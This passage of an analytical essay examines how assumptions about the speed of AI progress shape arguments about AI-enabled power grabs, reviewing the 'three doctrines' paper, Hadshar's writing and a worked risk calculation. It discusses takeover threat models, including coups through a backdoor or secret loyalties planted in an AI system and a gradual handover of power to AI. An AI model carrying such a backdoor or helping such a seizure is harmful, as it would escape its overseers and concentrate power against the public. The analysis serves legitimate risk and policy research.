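The third step is the difficult one because some other assumptions must change along with the speed. For example, a reader who slows progress down must also shrink the leader's advantage. But the law, the leaders' ambitions and the abilities that AI eventually reaches should stay the same, since none of them follows from speed alone. The date human-level AI arrives should also stay the same, because AI could reach that level in 2028 and take fifteen years to go much further, or reach it in 2060 and go much further within a month.

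RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a similar method for organisations. Their unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions their leaders had forgotten they were making. Its author, James Dewar, starts with a plan, identifies its assumptions, and picks out those that are both load-bearing (the plan needs them) and vulnerable (plausible events could break them). In an account of power grabs, the speed of AI progress is a good candidate for such an assumption, because forecasts of it vary so widely.

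Hadshar did something like this in the comments on *New 80k problem profile*. A reader had cited Wei Dai's argument that human-level AI would greatly increase economies of scale. Organisations now stop growing partly because large numbers of people are hard to coordinate, which might not be true of copies of one AI system. Hadshar replied that this would lead to extreme concentration only if there were also a big capability gap. If many countries had similarly powerful AI, she saw no reason why one of them would dominate. Wei Dai's argument therefore depends on whatever speed assumption lies behind the gap. Her reply works less well for companies in a single market, where the largest firm may be able to undercut its rivals even if they all have the same technology.

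By this test, the coups report depends on a fast jump mainly for its secret army, while *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes that progress continues, but not that it is slow.

### The three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, by Alex Amadori and three colleagues, is a harder case because it links speed to danger for whole schools of thought. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first country or company to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone. Under the *extinction doctrine*, people lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over many human tasks but leaves the existing economic and political order in place.

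Together, the doctrines describe five ways most people could lose power. The table reverses the speed of AI progress that each doctrine's supporters usually expect, so progress is slow for the first three ways and fast for the last two.

| Route | Doctrine | What it needs | With the speed reversed | Do the authors state the dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country disarms its rivals | Dominance | An overwhelming capability gap | Fails unless something else creates the gap | Yes |
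| "Snap coup" inside the winning country | Dominance | AI that nobody else can match, or a backdoor in AI the state already uses | Only the backdoor version works | No |
| Gradual handover to AI | Extinction | Wide deployment and strong competition | Works | There is none |
| Concentrated wealth | Replacement | AI that replaces most workers | Works | There is none |
| Mass manipulation | Replacement | Persuasive AI in wide use | Works | There is none |

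The case for world domination openly depends on speed. Amadori and colleagues argue that automated research would widen even a small lead until nobody could close it. They also quote Aschenbrenner's expectation that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". But if the advantage takes years to reach the battlefield, a rival six months behind will have its own superintelligence well before then, unless the leader finds a quicker way to stop the rival.

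The single paragraph on coups warns that the winning country might not stay stable, because whoever controlled a superintelligent system, such as an engineer or hacker who had put a backdoor in it, could subvert any political or military authority. In a slow takeoff, the courts, the army and rival companies could all have AI about as good as the plotters', so controlling one system would no longer put anyone beyond restraint. But plotters with a backdoor wouldn't need better AI than everyone else if the army already ran on the compromised system, and slow progress would give the army time to adopt it. The backdoor example therefore depends on how widely the system has been adopted, which the paragraph doesn't mention.

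The paragraph's placement is a bigger problem, because Amadori and colleagues discuss coups only under a doctrine whose supporters expect superintelligence soon. In their footnotes, they quote the coups report on exclusive access and secret loyalties, but not on armies that openly obey a head of state, which is one of the routes that depend least on speed. A reader who expected slow progress would turn to the replacement doctrine and find unemployment, concentrated wealth and manipulation, but no coups. The authors also leave coups out of their conclusion, where they warn only of geopolitical tension and the replacement doctrine's more ordinary risks if superintelligence is further off than some people think.

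The extinction doctrine includes a gradual route, although its supporters expect fast progress. On this route, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition pushes organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI, which requires no jump in capability.

Testing the replacement doctrine means asking what would happen if progress were fast. Machines would still take people's jobs and income would still shift to the owners of capital, only sooner, so the dangers the doctrine describes don't depend on slow progress. Its reassurances may, however. Supporters expect separate sovereign states to survive and no single actor to gain control over all the others, and a fast takeoff would threaten both.

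Amadori and colleagues say only that supporters typically expect slower progress, and they name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei as exceptions. What supporters expect may differ from what their argument depends on. The experts quoted as evidence, including the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, think that human-level AI is years or decades away, or that current methods won't produce it. None of the quotations is about how quickly AI would improve after reaching that level.

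Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei under all three doctrines, on turning a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, on a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe, and on a future in which AI does most jobs within a familiar political order. Someone who forecasts rapid progress can evidently stress any of the three.

The paper thus states the speed assumption behind its account of world domination but not the one behind its account of coups. This is a modest fault, because the paper is about the range of expert opinion, not ways to seize a state. Its main recommendation, early international coordination, is openly a hedge, since Amadori and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait for experts to agree about superintelligence, because by then there may be too little time or goodwill left.

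Stead and Hobbs avoid assuming a single speed by listing gradual, rapid and instantaneous ways to gain better AI. They also include unequal access to hardware, which can concentrate power without any takeoff. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced chips.

Authors can also answer the question directly. Qureshi began her 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar by wondering whether the worry required extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion. Hadshar said she expected significant capability gaps and delays in deployment even without a massive intelligence explosion. She also expected rich people to have much more computing power than others and to turn their money into AI labour more efficiently. The two-month gap between the best public models in late 2026 is weak evidence of the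 size of the gap between a company with enormous data centres and everybody else.

### How speed beliefs set priorities

Once a reader knows which conclusions depend on speed, the next step is to weigh them, and a simple calculation helps. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose the chance of a successful seizure is 10% in a world where AI takes off fast and 2% in a world where it takes off slowly. The chance of a successful capture is 3% in the fast world and 8% in the slow one. If p is the probability of a fast world, the overall risks are

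seizure: 10% × p + 2% × (1 − p)
capture: 3% × p + 8% × (1 − p).

Seizure and capture are equally likely when the probability of a fast world, p, is 6/13, or about 46%. Anyone who puts p higher than that should expect seizure more than capture.

If the assumed risk of capture in a fast world is 9% instead of 3%, and nothing else changes, the balance point moves to 6/7, or about 86%.

| Chance of a fast world | Seizure | Capture, if 3% in a fast world | Capture, if 9% in a fast world |
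|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 46% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| 70% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 8.7% |
| 86% | 8.9% | 3.7% | 8.9% |

An author who thinks a jump in AI progress would cut gradual capture short might put the chance of capture in a fast world at 3%. Another, convinced by the Apex scenario, in which an intelligence explosion happens without a coup, might put it at 9%. If both gave a fast world a 70% chance, they would agree about AI progress but disagree about which danger is greater. The ranking depends as much on what an author expects to happen in each world as on how likely each world is. If the estimate for capture in a fast world rose above 10%, capture would be the greater risk in both worlds, and no evidence about speed could change the ranking.

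Priorities also depend on how bad each outcome would be and how easily it can be prevented. Someone persuaded by the argument about a single dictator might count a seizure as twice as harmful as a capture. With the original figures, this lowers the balance point from 46% to about 19%, so this person could put seizure first while thinking a fast world unlikely. If a given budget could remove either a fifth of the seizure risk or a twentieth of the capture risk, spending it on preventing seizure would prevent more power grabs even if capture were three times as likely.

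### What a wrong assumption costs

A government that doesn't notice its own assumption about the speed of AI progress may protect itself against the wrong people. Suppose ministers in the invented republic expect company executives to attempt a takeover within two years. They order audits of the company's models, tighten its security and give the president's office new powers over the company. Progress turns out to be slow, so the company never gets far enough ahead to threaten the army. But the ministries go on losing staff, and a later president inherits the new powers.

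*Extreme power concentration* warns of this kind of backfire, in which more government oversight makes a power grab by a company harder but one by officials easier. That could be worthwhile in a fast takeoff. But in a slow takeoff, heads of state are the greater danger, so the ministers would have increased the more serious risk.

Ministers who wrongly expected slow progress might spend the same two years on retraining, tax reform and competition law, all of which could help against capture. But if one company's AI then leapt ahead, no auditor would have access to its best model, and one person's order would still be enough to move the army.

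According to *New 80k problem profile*, people often work on measures that help against only one kind of danger. Hadshar thinks this may be fine if the dangers are similarly important, but she would like more analysis of whether they are.

People who make a wrong assumption also look for the wrong warning signs. Dewar recommends *signposts*, signs that an important assumption is failing. Someone who expects a jump will watch test scores and how far some companies are ahead of others. Both could look unremarkable during the republic's fifteen-year capture, even in the year when the AI firms' threat to leave became more costly than a general strike. Someone who expects gradual change will watch employment and tax revenue, which might hardly move before a coup.

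Some signs may come too late. Hadshar suspects that people could pass an early point of no return in losing their ability to understand events, after which they would probably lose the other contests too. She found surprisingly little research on how this might happen, so it isn't clear which signs to watch for.

### Measures that help at either speed

A measure that works against several routes to power would make a mistake about speed less harmful. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests transparency about who is using which AI capabilities and with how much computing power. If an executive secretly set a million copies of a company's best model to work on military planning, the records should show it. They could also show that one supplier handled most of a ministry's decisions and that its share was growing. For an army loyal to the president, they would show how much AI the army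 used but not whose orders the AI would follow, so auditors would still have to examine the systems themselves.

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she expected outsiders to know little about AI capabilities, private deals and the allocation of computing power unless somebody changed that. Her article, *Extreme power concentration*, adds that companies may find it technically difficult to share such information without leaking secrets, and that people seeking power have a strong incentive to hide what they are doing. Those already in authority might also abolish a transparency requirement when it became inconvenient.

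Information is also useless to people who can't interpret it or act on it. In the interview, Hadshar favoured public tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI. These measures would help people understand the records but wouldn't restore lost leverage. In year fifteen of the republic's capture, citizens with a perfect report would know exactly which firms they depended on but would still have little to threaten those firms with.

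Other broad measures may also rest on assumptions about speed. A commenter on Hadshar's post proposed banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that dangerous concentrations of power may not require superintelligence, so a ban might have to cover human-level AI and begin quite soon. A ban on superintelligence alone would block most plans for world domination, but loyal armies and gradual capture would still be possible.

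Tighter security at AI companies is another example. Hadshar expects it to reduce power concentration overall because it makes secret loyalties harder to insert, although it also slows the spread of AI to others. That seems right if rivals are close behind and can catch up on their own. In a fast takeoff, preventing theft would also protect the leader's growing advantage, so the overall effect is less clear.

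Even transparency depends on speed, because someone has to decide how often companies must report. Quarterly reports would be enough to follow a capture that took fifteen years. But if AI progress ran at ten times the normal pace, a company would make two and a half years' worth of progress between reports.
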